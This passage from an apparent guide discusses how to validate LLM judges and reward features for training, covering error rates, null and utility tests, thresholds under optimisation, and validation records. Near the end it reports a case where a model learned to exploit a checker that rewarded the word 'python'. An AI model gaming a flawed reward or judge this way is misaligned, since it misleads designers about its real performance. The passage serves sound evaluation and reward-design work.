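Zhu tests the judge itself by comparing its verdicts with trusted labels. The judge gave credit for 10.4% of the items that an answer lacked (the *false-accept rate*) and withheld credit for 0.1% of the items that were present (the *false-reject rate*). The overall error rate of 4.72% doesn't show that the judge is lenient. For example, it credited an answer about refrigerators with describing an expansion valve, which the answer never mentioned.

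| Question | Statistic | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Does the judge give or withhold credit wrongly, and on which criteria? | False-accept and false-reject rates for each criterion | Trusted labels |
| How often is its overall pass or fail right? | Accuracy against the labels | Trusted labels |
| Do its verdicts depend on how the instructions are worded? | Variation between wordings | Several wordings of the same instructions |
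| Do the checklist items rank answers consistently? | KR-20 | Only the verdicts, but it describes the items and answers too |

The designer can use error rates for each criterion to decide what to rewrite. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. Finding no errors on a single item is weak evidence, though, because each item was absent from only about six answers. With no errors in six cases, the false-accept rate could still be as high as 39%.

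A program can also decide which criteria to keep. *RAR²* (2026) introduced a method in which a judge scores each of 16 answers several times. The method keeps a criterion if there is sufficient confidence that at least half of the variance in the answers' average scores comes from differences between the answers rather than from the judge's inconsistency. On HealthBench, unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal. Filtering them out raised a small model's score from 46.2 to 49.7 and a larger model's from 69.7 to 74.3.

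This filter doesn't compare the judge's verdicts with correct ones, so it can keep a criterion that the judge consistently misreads. In the same experiments, making the judge always choose its most probable output improved its stability but reduced its agreement with experts by more than 15%. The filter also keeps certain criteria for normative reasons, however noisy they are. If a judge is inconsistent about "does not recommend a dangerous dose", repairing the criterion is better than dropping it, which could leave nothing in the reward to discourage dangerous doses. Dropping a feature makes more sense when another one already covers it, or when people can't agree on what its name means.

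### Can a judge pass one test and fail another?

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) gave judges two tests, with pass marks fixed in advance. In the *null test*, the judge compares two identical answers and should declare a tie. In the *utility test*, the judge should choose the answer that the dataset labels as better. To pass, the 95% upper bound on false preferences had to be below 5%, and the lower bound on correct choices had to be at least 75%.

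| Judge and instructions | Preferred one of two identical answers | Chose the better answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | Passed both |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | Missed the utility mark |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | Passed both |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | Missed the utility mark (lower bound 74.5%) |
| gpt-oss-120b, neutral | 2 of 102 | 89.2% | Missed the null mark (upper bound 6.0%) |

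Strict instructions made Qwen2.5-32B much more likely to declare a tie. A tie is always right in the null test but always wrong in the utility test, where the model's ties rose from 1 to 67 out of 204 comparisons. In the gpt-oss result, two failures in 102 cases are too many to rule out a true rate of false preferences above 5%, but they don't show that the judge's rate is that high.

A judge can also do well overall but badly on one kind of task. On 485 further tasks, another judge passed both tests under strict instructions and chose the better answer 79.7% of the time. On tasks about following instructions precisely, it chose the better answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons (37.7%). A designer would have been wrong to accept that judge for a feature called "follows the instructions exactly" based on its overall score.

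### How low must the error rate be?

A designer can start with the cost of a failure. If a failure costs c and the designer accepts an average loss of ℓ per run, the feature may fail in at most ℓ/c of runs. With an accepted loss of ten cents per run, a feature whose failures break a $10 plate may fail in at most 1% of runs, and 300 tests without a failure can support that limit. For a $1,000 vase, the limit is 0.01%, which would take about 30,000 such tests to support.

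Optimisation lowers the limit further. If a small share p of paths is scored too high, as in the hidden-plate example, an arm that compares n paths will pick one of those wrongly scored paths with a probability of roughly np. To keep that below 1% while comparing 100 paths, p has to be below about 0.01%, even for $10 plates. The formula leaves out scores that are too low, because they make a path less likely to be picked. Reinforcement learning doesn't have a fixed n, so the formula gives no safe limit for it.

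Some errors can also be worse than others. The strict instructions reduced Qwen2.5-32B's wrong choices from 35 to 16 but added 66 ties and one unreadable verdict. If an unreadable verdict is as bad as a wrong choice, the strict version is better only when a tie is less than about 27% as bad. Usami and colleagues propose calculating expected loss in this way instead of relying on their own pass marks, which they describe as working rules.

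No general threshold has been established for any of these statistics. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) comes closest to providing one. It analyses a simple model of training with random errors, using J, the rate at which a judge accepts good answers minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. In the model, training improves the agent if J is above zero, has no systematic effect if J is zero, and makes the agent worse if J is below zero. The judge in Zhu's study is far above this threshold, with J ≈ 0.90.

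Real training is less predictable. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to program while randomly reversing the rewards for whole groups of answers. The average drop in performance was within one percentage point at error rates of up to 20%, but they warn that their results do not establish a general tolerance threshold.

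Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In another study in the survey, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. An error rate measured before training doesn't show whether the errors are random or follow a pattern the model could learn, so the designer also has to find out what the errors have in common.

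Until better evidence exists, the designer has to set a threshold for each use before seeing the results. The table gives a rough starting point.

| | Light optimisation, such as choosing among a few paths | Strong optimisation, such as long reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap, reversible errors** | A few dozen tests and moderate agreement with a reference may be enough | Look for errors the agent could exploit, and retest during training |
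| **Costly or irreversible errors** | Hundreds or thousands of tests, concentrated on the costly situations | Do not rely on the feature alone; add an independent safeguard, such as a physical barrier or human approval |

### What should a validation record contain?

A later user of the feature needs to know what the designer tested. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes five forms, with 45 questions in all, for documenting language models used as judges. The questions cover the concept and its criteria, the exact model and prompt, the test cases, the results and the harm that wrong scores could do. It is easy to skip the questions about what the criteria miss and how the designer decided when to stop refining the judge. The paper presents the forms as good practice and doesn't test whether they lead to more valid judges.

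For a reward feature, a shorter record could cover the essentials. The entries here are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Phrase | "Distance from fragile objects" |
| Operational definition | Shortest distance from the surface of the arm or its load to anything a light knock would break |
| Implementation version | Distance program 3.1, object detector 12, camera model and settings |
| Populations tested | 600 simulated kitchen scenes in three groups, and 40 real ones; none in dim light |
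| Results | Failures and upper bounds for each group, direction of the errors, reference measurement, threshold set in advance |
| Known failures | Misses clear glass against a window |
| Retest after | A new detector, camera, type of room or type of load; a change in training method; growing errors during training |

The results should include cases that the feature could not score. In Zhu's study, with a pass mark of five items, the judge's pass or fail was right for 92.8% of the answers with usable verdicts. Counting unusable verdicts as errors lowers that to 79.5%.

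For a judge, the implementation includes the model, the prompt, the sampling settings, the software that reads its verdicts and the service that runs it. Usami and colleagues treat a judge as new if any of these changes. One model in their study put formatting marks around 211 of its 612 verdicts, which made them invalid under the required format. A company can also change a model without changing its name, so the designer should rerun a few stored cases regularly. After a deliberate change, the designer can use the old cases to check whether anything got worse, but needs new ones to estimate the error rate fairly.

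### What if there is time for only a few tests?

Small tests are good at finding common faults. Twenty random scenes have an 88% chance of exposing a fault that affects 10% of scenes, but only an 18% chance if it affects 1%. A small test can also be enough to accept a feature if the tolerated error rate is high. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false alarms in 20 cases, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, below its preset limit of 20%. The paper limits this claim to the kinds of case it sampled.

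Well-chosen tests can give much stronger evidence than random ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an illustrative calculation. Suppose a test fails 90% of the time if a system has a certain fault and 10% of the time if it doesn't. A pass is then nine times as likely without the fault as with it. To get equally strong evidence that a failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%, a tester would need about 4,400 random trials without a failure. Moving a plate towards the bowling ball is a well-chosen test, not a random trial.

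Chehbouni and colleagues recommend a pilot study that mixes random cases with difficult ones and starts with known biases and likely edge cases. Two recent projects show what a check of about 100 trajectories can provide:

- *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) took ten trajectories from each of ten stages of training. The judge agreed with people on 89.3% of 664 rubric items, a figure that doesn't reveal which criteria were at fault.
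- For *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists scored trajectories chosen to cover different models, levels of difficulty and judge scores. Agreement was 91.8% over 1,080 items, and the most common error was giving full credit for a partly satisfied criterion. That finding tells the designer what to fix.

Repairs can also be selective. According to Gupta and Joshi, fixing the 18 worst sets of tests in Zhang's study of leaky programming rewards removed about half of the wrongly given reward.

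In one afternoon, a designer could read the code, run the edits described earlier, and watch 20 random trajectories and the 20 with the highest scores. If nothing fails, that is enough testing to start a short training run in a simulator, with a date set for the next check, but not enough to let the arm carry a bowling ball past a $3,600 vase.
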